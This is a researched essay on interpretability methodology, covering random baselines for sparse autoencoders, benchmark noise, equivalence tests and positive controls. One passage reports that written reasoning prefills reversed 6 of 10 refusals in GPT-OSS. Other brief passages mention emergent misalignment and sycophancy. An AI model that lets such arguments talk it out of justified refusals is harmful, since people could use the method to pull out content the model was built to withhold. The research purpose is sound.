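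In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that automatic scores separated random from trained networks with a single layer. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a concept in language often goes with a rare word, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. One standard measure is how much worse the network predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. It can't be used to compare random and trained networks, because a random network predicts text badly either way.

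### How the claim narrowed

Heap and colleagues first released this work in January 2025 as a preprint titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, has a title about the metrics instead. They now write that the scores for trained and random networks are similar "in many settings", and state that they do not claim autoencoders capture no more from trained networks than from random ones.

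The narrower claim is consistent with an objection to the original one, that part of the effect comes from the automatic scoring. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe and recognise, so it gets an excellent score. A feature for sarcasm is harder to describe and recognise. If random networks yield many simple features and trained networks yield a mixture of simple and complex ones, their average scores can be similar even though their features differ.

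Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise. Entropy is only a rough stand-in for abstractness, since the control had high entropy throughout, but it showed a difference that didn't appear in the average scores.

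It is still unclear why random networks produce readable features. Text may already consist of many sparse features packed into fewer dimensions, and multiplying by random weights would preserve that structure. A random network may also add such structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed plain noise through a small random network, and the output was almost as easy to encode sparsely as when the input had sparse structure built in.

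Later papers have tended to repeat the broad version of the claim. Méloux and colleagues cite the preprint as showing that autoencoders recover apparently interpretable components from random networks, which is accurate but omits that these components are mostly tied to single words. Narrowing a published claim is therefore only a partial correction, because readers of the first version may never see the second.

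### Autoencoders with random parts

Another way to build a baseline is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder decides which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder holds one direction per feature and adds up the directions of the active features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three baselines in their February 2026 preprint, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

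- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions, and each may move during training as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so what triggers each feature is largely fixed in advance. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

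The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a dictionary of 73,728 features. In the headline result, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 on automatic interpretability and the baseline scored 0.87. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier using only that feature sorts them. Guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing transfers feature values from one word to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

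The comparison is less damaging than it looks because each number comes from whichever baseline did best on that score. The table gives fuller results for one type of autoencoder. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
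| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every metric. The frozen decoder comes close on sparse probing but is far behind on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing but is far behind on probing. Comparing a method with the best of several baselines is a reasonable strict test, but readers of the headline could easily assume that one random autoencoder matches the trained one on everything. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests with three random seeds across two models and several layers. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.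 These counts slightly overstate the trained autoencoder's advantage, because they include at least one baseline that failed to learn anything, with an explained variance of 0.000.

Some of the ties between baselines and trained autoencoders in causal editing may show only that none of the autoencoders could edit the model. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones.

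The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√2304, or about 0.02, so training can align a feature with a meaningful direction about thirty times more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction, but a feature may be useful without pointing exactly the right way. They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a cosine of at most 0.31 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while sparse probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637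 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The learned part of the direction therefore seems to matter rather little for these scores, which supports their main point.

In every baseline, one half of the autoencoder still learns from a trained network's activations. This explains how a baseline with frozen parts could produce a feature that the scoring model described as "words expressing kindness", which is close to what the politeness group was looking for. Korznikov and colleagues offer a second explanation for the probing scores, that some of the tens of thousands of features will line up with a concept by chance.

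### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so comparing autoencoders with one another can't show that any of them is right. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size and counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

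When all features were equally common, the autoencoders explained 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, the better of the two architectures explained 71% of the variance and recovered 297 features (9%), almost all of them among the most common.

The two percentages are largely compatible because variance depends on how often each feature is active, whereas the recovery rate weights all features equally. At the frequencies used here, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an autoencoder that learned only those would reconstruct much of the data.

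The test may also be harder than finding features in real models, because the number of active features was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 7% in the Gemma autoencoders with 160 active features. The results also depend on the architecture. A later revision tested four architectures. Three recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with correlated features. But on real activations, freezing parts of a TopK autoencoder lowered its scores no more than freezing parts of the others lowered theirs, so TopK's success on artificial data may not carry over.

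The synthetic test is still the best evidence here that autoencoders can miss the features they are meant to find, because the true features are known and can be compared directly with the learned ones. It shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. It doesn't measure what share of Claude's or Gemma's features an autoencoder recovers, since that depends on how those models store information.

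### How reliable are the scores themselves?

Both sets of experiments treat a small gap between a random and a trained version as a tie. Whether that is fair depends on how much the scores vary on their own. In a May preprint, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the collection of tests that most researchers use to compare autoencoders. The probing and editing tests above come from SAEBench.

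Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation s, two single runs must differ by about 3.9 × s for the difference to be reliable at the 5% level. We can use this to roughly check the headline numbers above, since Chanin also used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, though with a different autoencoder.

| Score | Fully trained | Best baseline | Gap | Smallest reliable difference |
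|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.004 |

The interpretability gap is about twice the threshold, so training probably helps a little there. The probing gap is within the noise of a single run. The editing gap exceeds the threshold but may not be reliable, because the threshold covers only the noise from repeating a test on one autoencoder. In the frozen-baseline experiments, the editing score varied between seeds by 0.04 to 0.05, far more than the gap.

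Chanin found a worse problem than noise in two SAEBench tests that measure what happens when researchers delete the features most associated with a concept. At some standard settings, scores on these tests fell as training went on, as though an untrained autoencoder were better. On artificial data, scores on one of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, were also negatively correlated with the autoencoders' true quality when many features were deleted at once. Chanin advises against using either test.

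The remaining tests can distinguish very different autoencoders but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts, and found that only seven of 34 measures reflected differences between the variants more than expected by chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, each of the three starts gave a different winner. A group that tried four small improvements and ran the benchmark once would usually have a winner to publish, which the next group would build on.

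A tie with a random baseline is harder to interpret when the test is noisy, because a test that can't detect real differences between autoencoders could also miss the benefit of training. The most reliable test in the audit was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. For a single feature, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.004, so it would easily detect a gap of 0.03. Repeating the frozen baselines with sae-probes would be an easy way to find out whether training helps. The frozen baselines came closest to the trained autoencoders on automatic interpretability and causal editing, the two tests that Chanin couldn't check against known features because both need real language.

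### What a tie refutes

Suppose a group calls a feature meaningful when its automatic score exceeds 0.8, and that 85% of features from a trained network pass, against 80% from a random one. Passing then multiplies by 85/80, or about 1.06, the odds that a feature reflects something the network learned. A 50% chance before the test becomes 51.5% after it. The claim that a high average score shows an autoencoder has found what a network learned is therefore refuted, at least for the larger Pythia models. Good reconstruction is no better evidence, given the synthetic test.

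These results don't show that the features in trained networks are illusory. The random and trained networks in the Pythia experiments differed in how abstract their features were, and the fully trained autoencoders in Gemma and Llama outperformed frozen ones in most comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues present their baselines as a standard for future autoencoders to beat, not a verdict on the method. Other researchers have reported negative results on the separate question of whether autoencoders are useful in practice. If real models resemble the artificial data, autoencoders will find common features much more readily than rare ones. That would be a problem for safety researchers, because the features they most want to find, such as one for deception, may rarely activate.

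Averages also can't settle a claim about one feature. The politeness group could train a second autoencoder on a randomised copy of its model, search for a politeness feature in the same way, and compare the best feature from each. The random network's best feature will probably respond to "please" and "thank you", and may well get a higher automatic score because it is so simple. If the trained network's feature also responds to "would you mind" and "I'd be grateful if", but doesn't respond to a sarcastic "yes please", the group has found something that the words alone don't explain.

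## How can a refuted claim be told from a failed measurement?

Suppose the politeness group ablates its direction and the share of polite replies doesn't fall significantly. To count this as refuting the claim that the model uses the direction, the group has to rule out both that the experiment was too small to detect a drop and that a bug kept the ablation from reaching the model.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

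A non-significant result means that the data would not be surprising if the true effect were zero. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that this does not show the effect is absent, because the same data may be just as unsurprising if a real effect exists. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them had based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

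No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every estimate has some error. An experiment can rule out effects large enough to matter, but the group has to decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would make the claim worth making, called the smallest effect of interest. Here the group might decide that the direction matters only if removing it lowers the share of polite replies by at least five percentage points.

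The group also needs to know what its experiment could detect. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true effect that has a given chance, usually 80%, of producing a significant result. It is a multiple of the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall short. For 80% of them to pass, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

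minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

If about 80% of replies are polite, and the group uses n messages with the ablation and n different ones without it, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n). This is 0.05 with 128 messages per condition and 0.02 with 800. The minimum detectable effects are 14 and 5.6 percentage points. The smaller experiment would miss a true drop of 10 percentage points about half the time.

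The minimum detectable effect describes the design, and an estimate can be smaller than it and still be statistically significant. For example, an estimated drop of 0.045 with a standard error of 0.02 is significant, although the minimum detectable effect is 0.056. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains this common confusion. Another mistake is to calculate power afterwards from the observed effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) notes that this only restates the p-value, since a result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of 50%. A power calculation should use the smallest effect of interest.

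### The same estimate with two verdicts

Now suppose the ablation lowers the share of polite replies by 0.01, which is not significant with either sample size. To find out whether this result refutes the claim, the group can run an equivalence test, which combines two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a true effect of 0.05 or more, and the other whether they rule out −0.05 or less. If the data rule out both, the effect is too small to matter by the group's own standard. The group can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

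With 800 messages per condition, the interval is 0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.02, or −0.02 to 0.04, so the group has refuted the claim that removing the direction lowers politeness by five points or more. With 128 messages, the interval is 0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.05, or −0.07 to 0.09. This includes both zero and a five-point drop, so the result is inconclusive.

The smaller experiment could not have refuted the claim. Its interval extends 0.08 on either side of the estimate, so it would have reached past 0.05 even if the estimate had been exactly zero. If the true effect is zero, the larger experiment, with 800 messages, had only about a 60% chance of producing an interval that fits between the bounds. By Lakens's formula, an 80% chance requires bounds at least 2.9 standard errors from zero, which here takes about 1,100 messages per condition.

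The test against zero and the test against the smallest effect of interest can combine in several ways. These invented results all use bounds of ±0.05.

| Estimated drop | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict on a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No | Refuted |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.09 | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Refuted, though a smaller effect exists |
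| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Yes | Inconclusive, though some effect exists |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 to 0.15 | Yes | Supported |

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, because with enough data even a tiny difference becomes significant. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups of people differ in mood by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and the researchers care only about differences of at least 0.5. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the difference is significantly greater than zero and significantly smaller than 0.5.

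A refutation rules out an effect of a particular size. If polite replies fall from 80 in 100 to 79 in 100, the 90% interval for the drop runs from about −8 to 10 percentage points. This rules out a drop of 20 points, which may be enough to refute the claim that "the model relies on this direction", but it doesn't rule out a drop of five.

The verdict depends on the bounds, so researchers who choose them after seeing the interval can refute anything. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on ten models against a stated margin of ±0.03. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data support and lets readers decide whether it is tight enough. For the politeness group, that margin would be 0.043 with 800 messages and 0.092 with 128. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes the same approach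 but warns that such a margin only shows which effects the data exclude. It calls one result inconclusive rather than null because the margin, ±0.427, was too wide to rule out much. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, likewise calls one result a confirmed null at ±4.5 percentage points and another unresolved at ±15.2.

### Positive controls

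A narrow confidence interval can't refute a claim if the measurement is broken. If a bug means that the ablation never changes the model, the estimated effect will be zero with a very small standard error, and the equivalence test will indicate that the direction doesn't matter, whether or not it does. Running the same ablation on a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, would expose the bug.

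Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a control of this kind to support a negative result. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, and Nadaf had found a small set of directions that seemed to carry this change. One theory predicted that these directions would be flat, meaning that the model could move some way along them with almost no increase in loss. Nadaf measured the exponent that describes how loss rises with distance, which is 2 for an ordinary valley and higher for a flat direction. It was 2.001 for the suspect directions and 2.002 for random ones. When Nadaf planted an artificial direction with an exponent of 4, the procedure returned 4.00. The procedure could therefore have detected a flat direction, so its failure to find one is evidence against the prediction, although only for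 one model of 14 billion parameters.

A control can also show that a test works in one model and not in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a preprint, tested sparse autoencoder features that were unusually active on a particular word. If such a feature helps the model predict that word, removing it should hurt predictions of the word more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but associated with other words. To find out how many real effects the test misses, the researchers also removed directions calculated to influence predictions of the word. The test detected 90% of these in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, removing them often did not hurt predictions of the word more than other predictions, so a feature that fails the test there may still matter.

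Even in Pythia-160M, where 40% of the features passed the ablation test, the other 60% aren't necessarily irrelevant. If the test detected real feature effects as reliably as it detected the controls, about 0.40/0.90, or 44%, of features would have such an effect. But the control directions came from a calculation of what influences the word most directly, and the test probably misses weaker effects more often. Across both models, 65% of the features passed a different test, which activated each feature where it was normally silent, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests, so about a quarter failed only the ablation test.

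An experiment can pass its positive controls and still have too little statistical power. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio that included physiological recordings, found no effect in individual people, although its positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper concludes that such a result "can still be a negative result about nothing at all." A good positive control should be about as weak as the effect of interest. The politeness group could remove just enough of a direction that strongly affects replies to cause a drop of about five points, then check that its test still detects the drop.

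### Four broken measurements

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, a September 2026 preprint by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, describes measurements that were broken but still produced plausible numbers. They come from a research programme that studied whether a chat model's decision to refuse a request draws on its moral judgement, using four open models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Whenever a check exposed a fault, Reblitz-Richardson recorded the repair and the new verdict in a dated amendment to the preregistered plan.

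Reblitz-Richardson tested whether OLMo-3's refusal direction lies inside a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space built from directions that the model uses for moral content. The score, from 0 to 1, is the length of the part of a direction that lies inside the subspace. At the last token before the reply, where the model decides whether to refuse, a low score would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left each moral direction out of the subspace in turn and scored it. These directions should have scored high, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations. Because known moral directions failed the test, a low score for refusal at that token would not have been evidence that refusal has little to do with morality.

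The positive control scored below the null, a sign that the measurement had failed. The participation ratio at that token, which measures the effective number of dimensions, was 14.7, so three dimensions make up about a fifth of the space the activations use. A random direction typically scores about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, which is what the moral directions scored. The amendment declared the token invalid for this test and used the tokens of the request instead. It changed the scores from the invalid token to "no verdict" and reclassified the moral subspace as robust to the chat format, because the control scores matched at the valid position.

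Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction with the direction for moral judgement at the same token. The cosine between the two on OLMo-3 was about 0.10, against a null threshold of 0.41, and Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation. But with a threshold that high, roughly a third of random pairs would have a cosine at least as close to zero, so the measurement shows neither a link nor a separation.

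The random baseline was faulty on Qwen and Llama. A few dimensions in these models have enormous activations, and a single dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama. Random directions drawn with that covariance nearly all point along the same dimension, so the threshold for the cosine between two directions was 0.995 on Qwen and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.26 on OLMo-3. Thresholds this close to the maximum of 1 were the sign that the measurement had failed, since even two directions with nearly the same meaning would not have beaten 0.995.

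Reblitz-Richardson fixed this by rescaling every dimension to the same variance before computing the directions and the null. The participation ratio then rose from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. The amendment replaced the old geometric results with recomputed ones. The verdict for OLMo-3, which didn't have the problem, was the same before and after. After rescaling, the refusal direction scored 0.20 in the moral subspace and the controls scored 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the dominant dimensions instead, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls scored 0.45 to 0.55. Because refusal scored above the controls with one repair and below them with the other, this measurement can't settle whether refusal overlaps the moral subspace more than the controls do.

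The third fault was in measuring how much each attention head contributes to the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson split what OLMo-3 writes along this direction among its components. The ratio of the components' sum to the total should be 1, but it was 3.05. The result passed the programme's check, which required only a ratio of at least 0.90. Most models add each block's output directly to the residual stream, but OLMo-3 normalises it first. The calculation had skipped this step, which here shrank the output to about a third of its size.

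The repair multiplied every part by the scaling factor the model had applied to the whole block, which brought the ratio to 0.9999. The check now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. The amendment replaced the old breakdown, and some shares changed because each block has its own scaling factor. The share written by the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network between attention layers, rose from 0.23 to 0.384. The main patching result didn't change, because it measured the model's actual output without splitting it into parts.

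In the fourth case, the refusal score was already at its ceiling in one of the models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between paired requests, one of which crossed a moral boundary, and measured the change in refusal. On OLMo-3, refusal shifted by −0.083. On Llama, the changes went in both directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The patch worked on Llama, since it consistently shifted the model's moral judgement, but the scattered refusal results made it look broken. Llama already refused 83 to 100% of the boundary-crossing requests.

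Using data already saved, Reblitz-Richardson calculated that the interval for the key ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9 and that no feasible number of prompts would narrow it enough. Reblitz-Richardson then patched in the opposite direction, removing harmful content so that refusal could fall. The amendment voided tentative earlier evidence that Llama's refusals respond to more than harmfulness, but it did not refute the claim. Patching an earlier layer, before the refusal decision was settled, gave better evidence for the claim: the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone.

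### Other changes of verdict

Several amendments concern the same two mistakes, measuring at a ceiling and measuring too late. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the start of GPT-OSS's reasoning for it, arguing either that a request was harmful or that it was acceptable. Arguments for harm made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, while arguments for acceptability reversed none of seven refusals, so the decision seemed to be changeable in only one direction. A confidence interval of zero width was the warning sign, since this occurs whenever every observation in a group is the same. By a common rule of thumb, 0 out of 7 rules out only rates above about 3/7, or 43%. A series of increasingly strong arguments reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and the verdict changed to say that the decision is reversible.

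Llama also seemed to differ from OLMo-3 in how easily its refusals could be undone. At layer 16, an asymmetry score was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo-3, but Llama's answer was already settled by that layer. At layer 12, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and Llama's interval included zero. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew the claim that Llama has a special one-way latch.

An early headline claim, that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace, rested on 11 pairs of prompts. One patch had exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another had not. This is a poor way to compare two effects because the result depends partly on how precisely each was measured. With 23 pairs and a direct comparison of the two effects, the conclusion weakened to "the moral subspace transfers part of the effect". A later test with larger subspaces changed the conclusion again, to OLMo-3's refusals responding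 mainly to harm and to little else in the model's moral judgement.

These results come from one research programme and four models, and each failure appears on only one or two of the models. Reblitz-Richardson can't say how often the checks wrongly reject a good measurement, and the GPT-OSS results are a reason to worry. GPT-OSS's participation ratio at the deciding token is as low as the other models', yet its positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so a rule based on the participation ratio alone would have discarded a working test.

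The preprint also lists only the failures that somebody caught. One was in the abstract of Reblitz-Richardson's own earlier paper, which reported that late layers are 7 to 15 times more fragile than early ones. Most of this gap came from differences in the size of the activations, and the factor fell to about 2 after correction. The calibration checks missed the error, which was found after publication in a fresh reading of the programme's claim log.

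### An inconclusive result published as one

Some measurements work correctly but can't distinguish between the hypotheses. One example is a weekend experiment that an interpretability researcher posted on an online forum. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a large share of the variance in a model's activations, and many people took this as evidence that activations consist of sparse features. The researcher compared them with k-means clustering, a much cruder method that groups activations and replaces each with its group's average. If clustering did as well, good reconstruction wouldn't be evidence for sparse features.

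At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance in a small Pythia model, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active features matched it. Another researcher who tried to reproduce this got about 60% and traced much of the gap to a different definition of explained variance. With the standard definition, clustering explained 72 to 87%, comparable to basic autoencoders but less than better ones.

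The author corrected the post, kept the original text and charts in a comment, and revised the conclusion to treat the result as evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. Clustering amounts to an autoencoder with one active feature, and its score roughly fit the trend in the autoencoders' scores as the number of active features increased. Nobody knew what clustering should score if the activations did consist of sparse features. A quick check on random data gave about 70 to 85%, but the author warned readers not to trust that result.

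The corrected post is a good model for publishing an inconclusive result because it gives the question, the numbers, the error and the reason the experiment settles nothing. It also provides a baseline of 72 to 87% that reconstruction scores should beat before anyone treats them as impressive. The author added that the autoencoders in the comparison may have been weak, so an obvious next experiment is to repeat it with stronger ones.

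### A decision procedure

A group with a negative result can decide between "refuted" and "inconclusive" by answering four questions in order. The politeness group would answer them as follows.

1. **Did the positive control pass?** The group removes part of a direction with a known effect on replies and checks that its test detects the drop. If it doesn't, the measurement has failed and the group should look for a bug, a ceiling or a badly chosen position before drawing any conclusion.
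2. **Did the null leave room to detect the effect?** The known effect must score clearly above the random baseline, and the baseline must be well below the highest possible score. A cosine threshold of 0.995 fails this check, however carefully the group computed it.
3. **Was power sufficient?** Before the run, the group checks that the minimum detectable effect is no larger than its smallest effect of interest, and that the interval will probably be narrow enough to fit inside the bounds. After the run, it uses the standard error it actually obtained. If 1.645 standard errors exceed 0.05, no result could have refuted a drop of that size.
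4. **Does the interval exclude the effect of interest?** If the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the claim is refuted for drops of at least 0.05. If the interval crosses either bound, the result is inconclusive, and the group reports the interval so that others can combine it with their own data.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, a negative result is inconclusive, even if the interval is narrow. The verdict applies only to what the group tested, including the kind of ablation, since a claim can fail under mean ablation and hold under another kind. The entry in the claim log might read "refuted for drops of 0.05 or more, at layer 12, under mean ablation, on 1,600 English messages; control detected". Someone who later finds a drop of 0.03, or an effect at layer 20, can then see that their result doesn't conflict with the logged one.

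## What should be published when two measurement methods disagree?

Two methods can give different results for the same claim because one is broken or because they measure different things. A group should first rule out a broken method, for example by running positive controls and checking that the code reads and edits the same activation. If both methods pass, both results are probably true, and a paper that reports only one of them will mislead its readers.

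### Two true reports that seem to conflict

Suppose again that either of two components, A and B, is enough to keep a chat model's replies polite. This time the model replies politely whenever an internal signal exceeds 1. On polite messages, A and B each add 1.5 to the signal, and on rude messages neither adds anything. One researcher studies the components with activation patching, and another with ablation.

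| Experiment | Signal before | Signal after | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A from a polite message into a run on a rude one | 0 | 1.5 | Becomes polite |
| Patch B in the same way | 0 | 1.5 | Becomes polite |
| Remove A on a polite message | 3 | 1.5 | Stays polite |
| Remove B on a polite message | 3 | 1.5 | Stays polite |
| Remove A and B together on a polite message | 3 | 0 | Stops being polite |

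The patching researcher reports that either component is enough to make a reply polite. The ablation researcher reports that replies stay polite when either one is removed. Both are right, but the papers become misleading when they shorten these findings to "A controls politeness" and "A plays no role in politeness". People who read only the patching paper would expect removing A to switch politeness off, and people who read only the ablation paper would look for the mechanism elsewhere.

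Removing both components reveals the redundancy, but researchers who test components one at a time don't do this. Testing every pair also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and pairwise tests could miss redundancy among three or more heads.

### What patching and ablation measure

In the example, both interventions move the signal by 1.5, and the outcomes differ only because the signal starts in a different place. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the size of the movement can differ too. The theorem concerns a simplified model in which each component adds its contribution to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. It compares a donor input, which supplies the patched activation, with a receiver input, on which the researcher intervenes:

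change from patching = w × (component's value on the donor − its value on the receiver)

change from ablation = −w × (component's value on the receiver)

Here w is how strongly the component pushes the score. Patching therefore measures the difference in the component's value between two inputs, while ablation measures its value on one input. Either effect can be zero when the other is not. If a component has a value of 2 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it moves the score by 2w. If a component is inactive on the receiver and active on the donor, patching it changes the score, but ablating it on the receiver does not.

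Khemais also constructs cases in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one doesn't, even though both interventions act on the same input. With two components and w = 1, each component contributes 1 on the donor, for a score of 2, and −0.5 on the receiver, for a score of −1. Patching one component into the receiver changes the score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one changes the score to −0.5, which leaves the decision the same.

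The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and is mainly useful for making researchers state which quantity they measured. It assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, which is often false. Khemais cites earlier work in which later layers of a language model partly compensated for an ablated attention layer, called the Hydra effect. This compensation makes components look even less important under ablation, but the constructed example shows that the two methods can disagree without it.

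Khemais tested the idea on small transformers trained on an artificial lookup task. Each prompt lists pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and one more token. The marker determines whether that token is the key itself or a scrambled version that the network must unscramble before looking up the value. In one network, patching a single component flipped 85% of answers, but 57% of answers were still correct after the relevant directions were removed from the weights behind that component. This result is less clear than the constructed case because 43% of answers were wrong, but reporting only the patching result would have made the component seem indispensable.

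Two ablations can also conflict. In another of these networks, removing one attention head made the network unscramble tokens that didn't need it, and it gave the wrong answer expected from that error on 93% of the relevant inputs. Removing the same head together with the feed-forward layer in its block caused the opposite error, and the network treated scrambled tokens as if they were unscrambled 97.7% of the time. A group that ran only one of these ablations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the network's default behavior. These results come from an unreviewed preprint by a single author. They show that such conflicts happen in trained networks, but not how often they happen in large ones.

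### One circuit, many scores

The best-known disagreement concerns the circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to end a sentence, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The 2022 paper that identified the circuit reported that 87% of the model's preference for the right name survived when every attention head outside the circuit was ablated.

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the circuit with different but equally reasonable methods. The original researchers had used mean ablation, averaging over prompts that mention three different names. Resample ablation with the same kind of prompts gave systematically lower scores. The difference was clearly significant when the ablation removed whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not when it removed individual connections between heads.

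The choice between removing heads and removing connections mattered more. The original researchers described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads, which kept every connection among the remaining heads, including some outside the claimed circuit. When the 2024 researchers removed everything except the claimed connections, the typical score rose well above 100%. Their forum post on *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an average close to 150%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the claimed circuit reproduces the model less closely than the reported 87% suggested.

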